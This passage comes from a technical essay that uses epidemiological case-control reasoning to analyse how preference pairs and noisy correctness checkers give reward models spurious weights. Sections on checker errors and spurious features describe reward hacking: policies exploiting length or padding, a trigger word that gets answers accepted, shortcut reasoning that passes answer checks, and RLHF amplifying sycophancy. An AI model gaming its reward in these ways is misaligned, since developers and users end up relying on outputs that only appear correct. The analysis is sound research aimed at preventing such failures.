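The same thing can happen with preference pairs. In an invented example, a response that begins by writing an equation has an 80 percent chance of reaching the right intermediate result, and one that does not has a 40 percent chance. The final answer is right 90 percent of the time after a right intermediate result and 10 percent of the time after a wrong one. Overall, responses that begin with an equation are right 74 percent of the time and the others 42 percent, for an odds ratio of 3.9.

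Suppose a developer pairs a right answer with a wrong one only if both reached the right intermediate result or both missed it. The odds ratio for the equation drops to 1, because the equation helps only by making the intermediate result more likely to be right. The reward model cannot learn the value of the intermediate result either, because the two responses in a pair never differ on it. It would learn nothing about the two features that matter most, even though every pair is correctly labelled.

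This damage is easier to repair than the damage in the hospital study. The developer generated and labelled the whole response pool, which is the equivalent of the missing birth records. If the pool still exists, drawing new pairs from it without the extra restriction would recover the effect, but somebody who receives only the finished pairs cannot do this.

### The cost of finding a match

Close matches also take effort to find. Mansournia and colleagues argue that using that effort to recruit more subjects, matched less closely, may improve precision more.

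Most of the compute for building preference data goes into generating responses. A prompt with a 50 percent pass rate and eight responses yields an average of 14 right-wrong pairs. If a developer divides responses into ten equally common length ranges and keeps only pairs from the same range, the average falls to 1.4, assuming length is unrelated to correctness. Yielding about 14 pairs under this restriction would take 24 responses to the same prompt. Without the restriction, 24 responses split evenly across three similar prompts would yield an average of 42 pairs.

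Splitting responses into separate pairs can waste information even without extra matching criteria. Mansournia and colleagues recommend combining matched sets that have identical values of the matching variables, because keeping them apart makes the estimate more variable without reducing bias. By this reasoning, all responses to one prompt belong in one set. If four are right and four wrong, dividing them into four pairs uses only four of the 16 possible right-wrong comparisons. The other 12 add some information about the same eight responses, though they are not independent evidence.

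### What closer pairs leave out

Whether a restriction is harmful depends on what it holds constant. The table lists four ways in which paired responses can share more than the prompt, with the epidemiologists' reasoning applied to each.

| What the two responses share | What the pairs cannot show | What kind of feature this is |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote them | The value of anything that model always does or never does | Noise if it is a matter of style, part of quality if it is a good working method |
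| Their length | The value of length itself | Noise, or a result of quality |
| An opening, followed by one different step | The value of the approach taken in the opening | Part of quality |
| Everything except a minimal edit | The value of everything outside the edit | Noise and quality together |

Restricting pairs to one model works well if the models differ mainly in style. In the earlier example of two models that used headings at different rates, the restriction correctly brought the odds ratio for headings back to 1. But if the stronger model is more accurate because it checks every answer, and the weaker one never does, no pair from a single model can show that checking helps.

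Length is harder to classify. Padding makes an answer longer without affecting its correctness, but a complete derivation or a wrong turn also adds length, and both affect correctness. Requiring the two answers in a pair to have equal length stops a reward model from using length as a shortcut, but it also excludes many comparisons between a complete answer and one that skips necessary steps.

Pairs with a common opening help a model learn which step should come next, but they contain no evidence about whether the opening was a good idea. If both responses begin by setting up a long calculation when a symmetry argument would have solved the problem in two lines, the chosen response is just the one without a mistake. In DPO, the opening cancels exactly from the loss, because a response's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probability ratios, and identical tokens after identical text have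 identical ratios. Training can still change the opening's probability, but only as a side effect, because the network uses the same parameters to predict later tokens.

A minimal edit isolates a single error. If two solutions differ only in whether they give 7 × 8 as 54 or 56, and in the later steps that depend on it, neither tone nor layout can explain the label. But the pair also provides no evidence about clarity, completeness or choice of method. Editing can also introduce a confounder. *DCRM* cites earlier work in which a stronger model revised the rejected response to produce the chosen one. The revised passages come from the stronger model, and a reward model may learn to recognise that model's style.

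### Weights the pairs do not determine

Epidemiologists cannot estimate the effect of a factor they have matched on, but this does little harm. If they match on age, they do not report an effect of age. A reward model, however, must score every response, including responses that differ on the matched feature, so it implicitly gives that feature some weight, which the training pairs do not determine.

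A reward with two features shows how this works. Let f₁ be 1 if a response's reasoning is sound and 0 if not, and let f₂ be its length in hundreds of words. The score is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂.

If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in these features between the chosen and rejected responses, the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is −log σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂). Its gradient with respect to w₂ is

−[1 − σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)] Δ₂.

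When both responses in every pair have the same length, Δ₂ is always 0, so the gradient with respect to w₂ is also 0 and training leaves w₂ at its initial value.

For example, if w₂ starts at 0.3 and training brings w₁ to 2, a sound answer of 300 words scores 2.9, while an unsound answer of 1,100 words scores 3.3. Accuracy on held-out pairs of equal length would not reveal the problem, because w₂ has no effect on those comparisons. A policy trained against this reward model could raise its score by writing longer answers, or shorter ones if w₂ had started at −0.3.

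Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, would fix this simple case if length had no value, but not if length were part of quality, because the correct weight would then be nonzero. It also doesn't work reliably when features overlap in the internal state that the final layer uses to calculate the score. For example, the state might consist of two numbers, with sound reasoning adding (1, 0) and each hundred words adding (0.1, 0.5).

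If the final layer's weights start at zero and the two responses in each pair are equally long, training changes only the first weight. Once it reaches 2, the weights are (2, 0), and the reward model scores longer responses higher even though no training pair differed in length. Each hundred words adds 0.2 points, so a thousand extra words are worth as much as sound reasoning. Weights of (2, −0.4) would remove the effect of length and give the same training loss, but weight decay favours (2, 0) because its weights are smaller.

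Matching on a total also makes it impossible to estimate the values of its parts separately. If two responses are equally long and one has a hundred more words of checking, it must have a hundred fewer words of something else, such as padding. The pairs then determine only the difference in value between checking and padding. Per hundred words, values of 1 for checking and −1 for padding fit exactly as well as 3 for checking and 1 for padding. Under the second set of values, a policy can increase its reward by adding padding.

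These results follow from the algebra of a linear score. In a large network, training also changes the internal state, so the algebra does not predict the strength or direction of an accidental preference. It does show that removing a feature from the comparisons does not teach a reward model to ignore it. To learn to ignore the feature, the model needs some pairs in which it varies without predicting the label.

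### The case for close pairs

Pairs that differ in many ways can be worse than pairs that are too alike. In one *DCRM* experiment, the chosen responses were human-written GSM8K solutions and the rejected ones came from Llama 2 7B, the model being trained. After DPO on 6,725 problems, the model's test accuracy fell from 23.9 to 18.2 percent. The trained model tended to repeat sentences containing nonsensical calculations. The human solutions contained a higher proportion of digits than the rejected responses, and the model had learned to write more digits.

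In a second experiment, every chosen response came from Gemma 2 9B and every rejected one from the weaker Mistral 7B. Emoji and formatting symbols were more common in the chosen responses. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training were emoji, and the model's unadjusted win rate on general instructions fell from 10.4 to 9.0 percent.

*DCRM*'s measure of pair quality, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is meant to avoid such pairs. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, it is

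[σ(r_Δ) − 0.5] / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1).

Here r_Δ is the difference between the two responses' scores from an existing reward model, and e_Δ is the edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The third quantity, p_Δ, is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the model before training. The idea is that when a pair has a high value, most of the differences between its responses should be worth learning.

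The experiments used 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and trained three small chat models with DPO. Across training sets, the average value of the measure had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, somewhat stronger than the correlation for any of its three components alone.

A more direct test compared selecting pairs by the largest difference in score with selecting them by the highest value of the new measure, using the same pool of responses. The table gives the resulting models' length-adjusted win rates against a version of GPT-4.

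| Model trained | Source of the responses | Largest score difference | Highest calibrated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Two other models | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Two other models | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 2B | Itself | 27.0% | 28.1% |
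| Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 23.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2B | Two other models | 24.4% | 26.1% |

Some of these gains are small enough to be noise, but the larger score difference did not do better in any of the nine comparisons. The gains were smallest when Llama 2 learned from its own responses, possibly because those were already similar to one another.

Choosing pairs for similarity alone was much less useful. For Llama 2's own responses, the closest pairs, selected regardless of score difference, gave a win rate of 14.8 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for the full measure and 12.6 percent before training. *DCRM* explains that the closest pairs lack both useful and noisy differences. Their labels may also be less reliable, because a reward model is more likely to misjudge two responses that are nearly equal in quality.

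The selected pairs were also not especially close. For Llama 3.2's own responses, using the new measure reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens. Pairs that far apart can still differ in approach, organisation and explanation. The results therefore support avoiding needless differences, but provide little evidence about minimal edits.

On this point, the advice is consistent with the epidemiologists' caution, because Mansournia and colleagues still recommend matching on a few strong confounders, such as age in a study of cancer. Without matching on age, most cases would be old and most controls young, and the analysis would have to extrapolate between the two age groups. The model that wrote a response can be such a confounder when one model supplies most of the right answers. Matching on the model does little harm if each model's own responses still vary in the ways that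 matter.

The two approaches diverge when the existing reward model's scores don't reflect some part of quality. Edit distance counts every changed token equally, whether it belongs to an emoji or to a better proof. Only the score difference counts in a pair's favour, so an improvement that doesn't raise the score counts against the pair, and selection tends to remove such improvements from the training data along with the noise. Mansournia and colleagues recommend choosing each matching variable for its expected relation to the disease, which a general distance measure doesn't allow.

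If labels of right and wrong replace the reward model's scores in the measure, every outcome-based pair has the same score difference. The measure is then always highest for the closest pair, and choosing the closest pair was the rule that did worst for Llama 2. That rule might do better with reliable labels, since even a very close pair would still contain one right and one wrong answer. *DCRM*'s experiments cannot settle this, because they used general instructions and a reward model's labels.

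## Errors in the outcome label

Checkers make errors in both directions, which the calculations so far have ignored. A checker may reject an answer of 1/2 because the reference answer is written as 0.5, and unit tests may pass a program that fails on an input they don't include. The false positive rate f is the probability that a wrong response gets the label "right". The false negative rate g is the probability that a right response gets the label "wrong".

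Epidemiologists call a mistaken diagnosis misclassification of the outcome. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), calls it non-differential when exposed and unexposed people have the same chance of a wrong diagnosis, and differential when their chances differ. Non-differential errors usually weaken an association, whereas differential errors can create one. Women who work night shifts, for example, may attend fewer breast screenings, so doctors may miss more of their cancers, which is a differential error. A checker that rejects one in ten right answers at random makes non-differential errors, but its errors are differential if it rejects right answers only when they are written as fractions.

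### Wrong answers among the chosen responses

Let p be the true share of right answers to a prompt, which no longer equals the pass rate once the checker makes mistakes. Of all responses, a share p(1 − g) are right and labelled right, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong but labelled right. The share of "right" responses that are in fact wrong is therefore

(1 − p)f / ( p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f ).

By the same reasoning, the share of responses labeled wrong that are in fact right is pg / (pg + (1 − p)(1 − f)). The table gives both shares for two simple checkers.

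| True share of right answers | "Right" responses that are wrong (f = 5%, g = 0) | "Wrong" responses that are right (f = 0, g = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 66% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% | 2% |
| 5% | 49% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 83% | 0.1% |

False positives are most harmful on hard prompts, where there are many wrong answers to mislabel and few right ones to outnumber the mislabeled ones. False negatives are most harmful on easy prompts, where most answers are right.

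Taking one pair from every usable prompt gives hard prompts extra influence. Suppose p is 50 percent for half the prompts and 5 percent for the other half, f is 5 percent, and g is 0. If a developer drew chosen responses at random from all responses labelled right, only 16 percent would come from hard prompts, and 12 percent of all chosen responses would be wrong. Under the one-pair rule, a hard prompt counts as much as any other once a single response to it passes the checker. With eight responses per prompt, 36 percent of pairs come from hard prompts and 21 percent of chosen responses are wrong. With 30 responses per prompt, these shares rise to 49 and 26 percent.

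The problem is worse for prompts the policy can never solve, because every chosen response would be wrong. This checker would accept at least one wrong answer on 34 percent of these prompts with eight responses each, and on 79 percent with 30. More sampling therefore produces more pairs but also a larger proportion of bad ones. This is consistent with Rao and colleagues' finding that experts rejected a larger share of solutions on harder problems.

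### What the errors do to the scores

If errors are non-differential, a response with probability q of being right is labeled "right" with probability f + (1 − f − g)q. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses the same relation for preference pairs whose labels flip at different rates in the two directions. Because f adds the same amount to every response's probability, the prompt term no longer cancels. In the earlier example, two responses had odds of 4 and 1 of being right, and the better one won 80 percent of split pairs. It won the same share on a harder prompt that lowered both odds a hundredfold. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, it wins 79 percent on the easier prompt but only 60 percent on the harder one.

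Few of the mislabelled pairs are reversed. When g is 0, a false positive produces a pair of wrong answers, and if the error is non-differential, chance determines which one is labelled as chosen. Such pairs pull the score differences towards zero.

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* uses simulations to show that false positives can cause much more bias than missed infections. When tests missed some infections but never reported a false one, the estimated odds ratio was only 1 to 3 percent too high. When 1 percent of uninfected people tested positive, it was 8 to 38 percent too high, which made the vaccine look less effective. This is expected when most people do not fall ill, and the same applies to hard prompts because most answers to them are wrong.

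Differential errors are harder to detect because they look like real effects. Suppose a judge accepts 10 percent of wrong answers that open confidently and 2 percent of other wrong answers, and that a confident opening has no relation to correctness. The odds ratio between a confident opening and acceptance is then 1.2 on prompts where 50 percent of answers are correct, but 2.3 on prompts where 5 percent are. On the latter prompts, a reward model would add 0.8 points for a confident opening.

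### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the checker's verdict is the reward. Most of the error rates were measured on fixed sets of responses, so they apply equally to a pool from which a developer builds pairs. The last two columns of the table give the results of the formula above for some of these rates.

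| Checker | f | g | Wrong among chosen, p = 50% | Wrong among chosen, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 29% | 88% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model used as a checker | 2.0% | 39.2% | 3% | 38% |

Rules for comparing answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct. Acceptance rates depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Unit tests more often err by accepting incorrect code. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, pass 15.3 percent of the samples that a longer set of tests rejects, though only about half of those samples were wrong on inspection.

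Error rates also vary with the difficulty of the problem and with the policy that writes the responses. One checker that worked without a reference answer rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent in the easiest. As the policy grew stronger, the share of wrong responses this kind of checker caught fell from 68 to 17 percent. A developer who builds new pairs each round, as Pang and colleagues did, therefore can't assume that last round's error rates still hold.

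### What carries over from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a noisy checker gives wrong responses an average reward of f and right ones 1 − g, a difference of J = 1 − f − g. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a prompt from each response's reward. Gupta and Joshi explain that this removes f and leaves a learning signal scaled by J.

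In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive from this that random errors slow learning when J is positive, that learning stops when J is 0, and that the policy gets worse when J is negative. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, the direction of learning changed at 0, as predicted. Scores also depended on which type of error was more common. With J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

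For pairs, the factor that replaces J is 1 − a − b, where a is the share of chosen responses that are wrong and b is the share of rejected responses that are right. If errors are non-differential, the difference in how common a feature is between chosen and rejected responses equals the true difference multiplied by this factor. For the checker with f = 5% and g = 0, J is 0.95 on every prompt. The factor for pairs is also 0.95 when 50% of the responses to a prompt are right, but it falls to 0.51 when only 5% are. Pairing uses equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses, so the few false positives on a hard prompt make up a large share of its chosen responses.

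The prediction that random errors only slow learning doesn't apply to a fixed set of pairs either, because it is about a policy that keeps generating new responses for the checker to label. An error in a fixed set stays there however long training lasts.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one controlled experiment, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned the policy too little extra reward. Both results concern reinforcement learning, but such a trigger would also affect a reward model trained on pairs. In a pool with a true rate of 80 percent, a trigger that gets half of wrong answers accepted raises the odds of the label "right" from 4 to 9, so the reward model would score responses containing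 it about 0.8 points higher. Whether a policy later exploits this depends on whether it ever writes the trigger. The closest evidence Gupta and Joshi cite comes from reinforcement learning on preferences, where in some settings errors that depended on features significantly degraded a method designed to resist noise.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A checker that compares final answers may be accurate about them and still mislabel what the developer cares about. If the intended outcome is a sound solution, a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false positive. In one example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), the problem asks for m + n, and the solution finds 7 and 22 instead of 9 and 20, but both pairs add up to 29. In another, the equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct answer, x = 73, without explanation.

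*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports human checks of a model's solutions to 146 competition-level problems. The model answered 117 correctly, but only 58 of those solutions had sound reasoning. All 13 of its correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems came from unsound reasoning. If solutions with unsound reasoning count as faulty, the answer checker accepted 59 of 88 faulty solutions, a false positive rate of 67 percent.

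Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that used shortcuts such as guessing, numerical search or checking a remembered answer. A panel of language models flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition-level problems and 37.4 percent of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Among answers counted as correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1. On 300 solutions that experts also labelled, the panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions.

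Whether these are errors depends on the purpose. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product and tested nearby numbers. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended derivation, but a developer who wants only the six primes would have no reason to object.

These errors are differential, because the checker accepts faulty reasoning only when it reaches the right answer. In the earlier pool of 100 responses, using a shortcut was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, but every response that used one was labelled right. A reward model trained on pairs from that pool could increase the score it gives to shortcuts without limit.

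Reasoning can also be irrelevant to the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how much its answer changed. After reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of them. In 18 tasks the final dependence was close to zero, which suggests that the answer was already determined before the model wrote any reasoning. Outcome-based pairing would still label the whole response, including text that did not affect the answer.

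### Auditing, correcting and discarding

A developer cannot tell from the labels alone how many of them are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a reinforcement learning record with no outside information about correctness looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. The same argument applies to a labelled pool, so the developer has to check some responses independently.

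A random audit of 400 responses labelled right would estimate a 5 percent error share to within about 2 points. The share varies so much with difficulty that hard prompts need their own sample. Responses labelled wrong also need a separate sample. Checking final answers may be quick, but checking reasoning takes a lot of work. Ren and colleagues used 21 annotators with doctorates to check their 300 solutions, and their panel of models agreed with these experts only 75 percent of the time.

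Audits supply the error shares a and b, which epidemiologists also use for matched pairs. Högg, Petkau and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian analysis of pair-matched case-control studies subject to outcome misclassification*, correct the odds ratio using a subgroup of pairs with confirmed diagnoses and prior knowledge of how often each diagnosis is right. Using f and g directly ignores the case-control sampling, and *Adjusting for outcome misclassification* (2013) warns that such corrections can be severely biased in either direction. For example, with f = 5% and a true rate of 5%, 33% of the wrong responses in pairs are labelled right, because pairing keeps every usable false positive and discards most of the other wrong responses.

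When g is 0, the training loss has a simple correction. Let ℓ(y, y′) be the Bradley-Terry loss with y chosen and y′ rejected. A share a of the pairs consists of two wrong answers, so the average of

[ ℓ(chosen, rejected) − a ℓ(wrong, other wrong) ] / (1 − a)

equals the average loss on correctly labelled pairs. The second term uses two random responses to the same prompt that are both labelled wrong. This derivation assumes random pairing, non-differential errors and a known value of a for each prompt. Dividing by 1 − a also magnifies noise, about twofold when a is 49 percent and sixfold when it is 83 percent.

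Published corrections mostly address reversed pairs instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the robust DPO loss for labels that flip with probability ε:

[ (1 − ε) ℓ(chosen, rejected) − ε ℓ(rejected, chosen) ] / (1 − 2ε).

It breaks down as ε approaches one half, where the labels carry no information. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the win rate against a policy trained on clean labels fell from 45.9 percent when 10 percent of labels were randomly flipped to 34.5 percent when 30 percent were. Using the robust loss with the known flip rate raised the average win rate from 40.7 to 45.3 percent, which closed about half of the gap to parity at 50 percent.

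Correcting differential errors requires more information. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability vary between examples, but then the variation has to be estimated. Gupta and Joshi report that one correction for reinforcement learning failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes.

Dropping very hard prompts requires no audit, but the filter must use the observed pass rate because the true rate is unknown. In the mixed pool with eight responses per prompt, requiring at least two responses labelled right would lower the share of wrong chosen responses from 21 to 12 percent. This would remove 2 percent of the pairs from prompts with a 50 percent true rate and 68 percent of the pairs from hard prompts. About half of the discarded hard pairs would have contained a correct solution, and the reward model would have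 to judge hard problems mostly from what it learned on easier ones.

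## Which spurious features reward models learn

A feature can become more common among chosen responses because of the selection rule, confounding in the response pool or errors in the labels. Training treats these cases alike, and a short calculation gives the weight that a given imbalance produces. Experiments show which weights arise in practice, but most of these experiments used preferences from people or other models rather than correctness labels.

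### From an imbalance to a weight

When a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, the gradient for each weight is −[1 − σ(m)]Δ, where Δ is the feature's difference between the chosen and rejected responses and m is the difference between their scores. When all weights are zero, m is zero and 1 − σ(m) is one half for every pair. The first step of training therefore changes each weight in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses.

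For example, take 1,000 pairs and a feature that is either present or absent, such as a bulleted list. In 900 pairs, both responses have a list or neither does. In the other 100, only the chosen response has one 60 times and only the rejected response 40 times. The average difference is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so the first push is 0.01. As the list's weight w grows, the model fits the 60 pairs better and the 40 pairs worse, so the push from the 60 weakens and the push from the 40 strengthens. They balance when

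60[1 − σ(w)] = 40σ(w),

which gives σ(w) = 0.6 and w = log(60/40), or about 0.41. The same rule gave the odds ratio of 29/3 for oestrogen in the Los Angeles study.

The 900 pairs that do not differ on the feature slow the weight's growth but do not change its final value. If only ten of the 1,000 pairs differed on the feature, six in one direction and four in the other, the first update would be a tenth as large and the final weight would still be 0.41. A reward model trained on its data only once may stop well before a rare feature's weight reaches its final value.

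Optimization can magnify the effect of a weight of 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original policy, where each response's probability is its original probability times e^(r/c), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward and c is the strength of the penalty. If lists add 0.41 to the reward and are unrelated to the rest of it, the odds of writing a list rise by a factor of e^(0.41/c). With c at 0.1, that factor is about 58, and a policy that originally used lists in 20 percent of its responses would use them in 94 percent. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a 60–40 split in a tenth of the pairs could dominate a policy's style.

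### A spurious feature alongside a real one

The counting rule is exact only when the reward model has a single feature. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (May 2026) worked out what happens with several features in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They study DPO with a linear score and assume that score differences are still small. They call the features that determine a response's quality causal, to distinguish them from spurious ones.

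For one feature of each kind, scaled so that its average squared difference within a pair is 1, their solution reduces to

w_s = 2(μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²),

with the DPO constant β set to 1. Here w_s is the weight on the spurious feature, μ_s and μ_c are the average differences between chosen and rejected responses in the spurious and causal features, and ρ is the average product of the two differences. The spurious feature can gain weight through its own average difference, μ_s, or through its correlation with the causal feature, ρ. Moya and colleagues prove that if either is nonzero, w_s is "generically" nonzero as well.

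The exception to that theorem occurs when μ_s = ρμ_c. The spurious feature is then more common among chosen responses only to the extent that it accompanies real quality, and its weight is zero. Suppose μ_c is 0.3 for sound reasoning, and the correlation between sound reasoning and headings is 0.5. If headings are more common among chosen responses by 0.15, a reward model that can detect sound reasoning gives headings no weight, while a model that can detect only headings gives them a weight of 0.3. If a biased selection rule raises the difference to 0.25, even the first model gives headings a weight of 0.27. If headings are equally common among chosen and rejected responses despite accompanying sound reasoning, the first model gives them a weight of −0.4.

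A reward model should therefore rely less on features that accompany correctness as it gets better at judging correctness itself. A biased selection rule still affects it, because the imbalance the rule creates remains after controlling for the quality of the reasoning.

Moya and colleagues also ask whether more data would help. They divide a policy's shortfall after deployment into two terms. The first comes from estimating the weights on a finite sample, and their bound on it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The second comes from the change in how the spurious features relate to quality, and collecting more pairs from the same source does not change it. Similarly, interviewing ten times as many unrepresentative hospital controls would narrow the confidence interval but leave the odds ratio biased.

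One experiment used DPO to train a language model to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees only correlated with quality in the training data. The model chose the better hotel in 92 percent of new pairs with the same correlations. Accuracy fell to 74 percent when the correlations were removed and to 64 percent when they were reversed. In a separate test with small neural networks, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25 percent as the training set grew.

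### Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five stylistic features in both training data and trained models. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature, for example by turning prose into a list. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting appeared in both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The study tested four reward models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data.

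The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5 percent of pairs and the more verbose version higher in 60.1 percent. For jargon and vagueness, their scores contradicted the human majority's choice more than half the time. Their scores matched people's choices most often on structure, differing in only about 15 percent of pairs, because people liked lists too. On average across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

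To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent when only one used jargon. By the counting rule, these shares correspond to weights of 0.64 and 0.18. The researchers describe the labels as human preferences, although the Skywork collection also contains synthetic pairs.

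The 65.5 percent figure for the data is a share of noisy choices, while the 89.5 percent figure for the models is the share of pairs in which one score exceeded the other, by however little. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that training exaggerated the preference. If two responses differed only in structure, a reward model with a weight of exactly 0.64 would score the structured one higher every time. The size of the score gap would be a fairer comparison. The difference in sign between the two correlations is harder to explain this way, because turning scores into choices cannot make a model favour something it penalizes. For at least some of these features, the models seem to have learned a preference that people don't share when they see the feature in isolation.

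### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, report data that allow a rough test of the counting rule across several features. They measured how often six patterns appeared among the preferred and unpreferred responses in 700,000 preference pairs from mixed human and model sources. They also tested FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those pairs, using 200 new pairs per pattern, each made by removing the pattern from a response and leaving the rest unchanged.

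The odds ratios in the table are calculated from the published percentages. These don't show how often both responses in a pair use a pattern, so the calculation assumes that the two responses use it independently.

| Pattern | Preferred responses with it | Unpreferred responses with it | Approximate odds ratio | Reward model favours the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 15.0% | 10.8% | 1.46 | 68.5% |
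| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.39 | 95.5% |
| Link | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.14 | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 1.08 | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% | 15.9% | 0.96 | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.80 | 15.0% |

The reward model favours every pattern with an odds ratio above 1 and disfavours both patterns below 1. Apart from lists and bold text, the two columns also rank the patterns in the same order. Bold text appears in few responses, yet the model almost always favours it, as one would expect if the final weight depends on the odds ratio and not on how common the feature is. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers six patterns and one model, and other features that accompany the patterns could explain part of the result.

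Zhang and colleagues also changed the training data. They started with up to 71,600 general-instruction preference pairs labelled by GPT-4, deleted every example containing the pattern under study, and added a few pairs whose responses differed only in that the preferred one contained the pattern. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch on each dataset.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Favours bold text | Favours lists |
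|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

They conclude that less than 1 percent of biased data can create a strong bias. The counting rule makes this less surprising, because after the deletions none of the original pairs differed on the pattern. The added pairs supplied all the evidence about it, and all of them favored the same direction. The 0.70 percent amounted to at most about 500 pairs. If 20,000 of the original pairs had differed on lists and been evenly split, adding 500 would have raised the ratio only from 1 to 1.05. A small amount of biased data is most dangerous when it introduces a feature that is otherwise absent, as with the formatting marker in the Skywork data.

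In the first row of the table, a reward model that had seen no bold text in its preference data still favoured it in 57.5 percent of cases. With 200 test pairs, that figure is near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. The model may instead have given bold text an accidental weight, as can happen when training pairs never differ on a feature.

When Zhang and colleagues used the biased reward models to label data for DPO, the resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the original policy, which already used both often. This result agrees with the direction of the effect in the earlier calculation about optimization, but it doesn't test the effect's size.

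### Who wrote the response and who judged it

A reward model can also learn regularities that nobody listed in advance. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova looked for these in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (July 2026) by retraining the same 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on data from different subsets of users. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from the other five. They measured how far the models memorized a pair by the difference between the two groups' average probability of choosing the preferred response.

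They applied this to two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. Community has 137,000 pairs, each with two responses from the same model. They then used a second network to predict memorization from 84 features drawn from the responses and the datasets' records, and a standard attribution method to estimate how much each feature contributed.

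In PRISM, the most important recorded variable was which model wrote each response. The reward models never received the names of these models, so they must have picked up on style. They did well on unseen pairs in which a generally preferred model had written the chosen response, and much worse when the usually less popular model won. The pairs they memorized were exceptions of this second kind. The earlier analysis of mixed response pools predicts this association between which model wrote a response and whether it was chosen.

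In Community, the reward models did poorly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, but not on training pairs from the same group. Almost all these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. Both responses in a pair come from the same wave, so its effect cancels, and the models must have learned something about how this group's preferences differed. The closest parallel in an outcome-based dataset would be a change of checker or test suite partway through collection.

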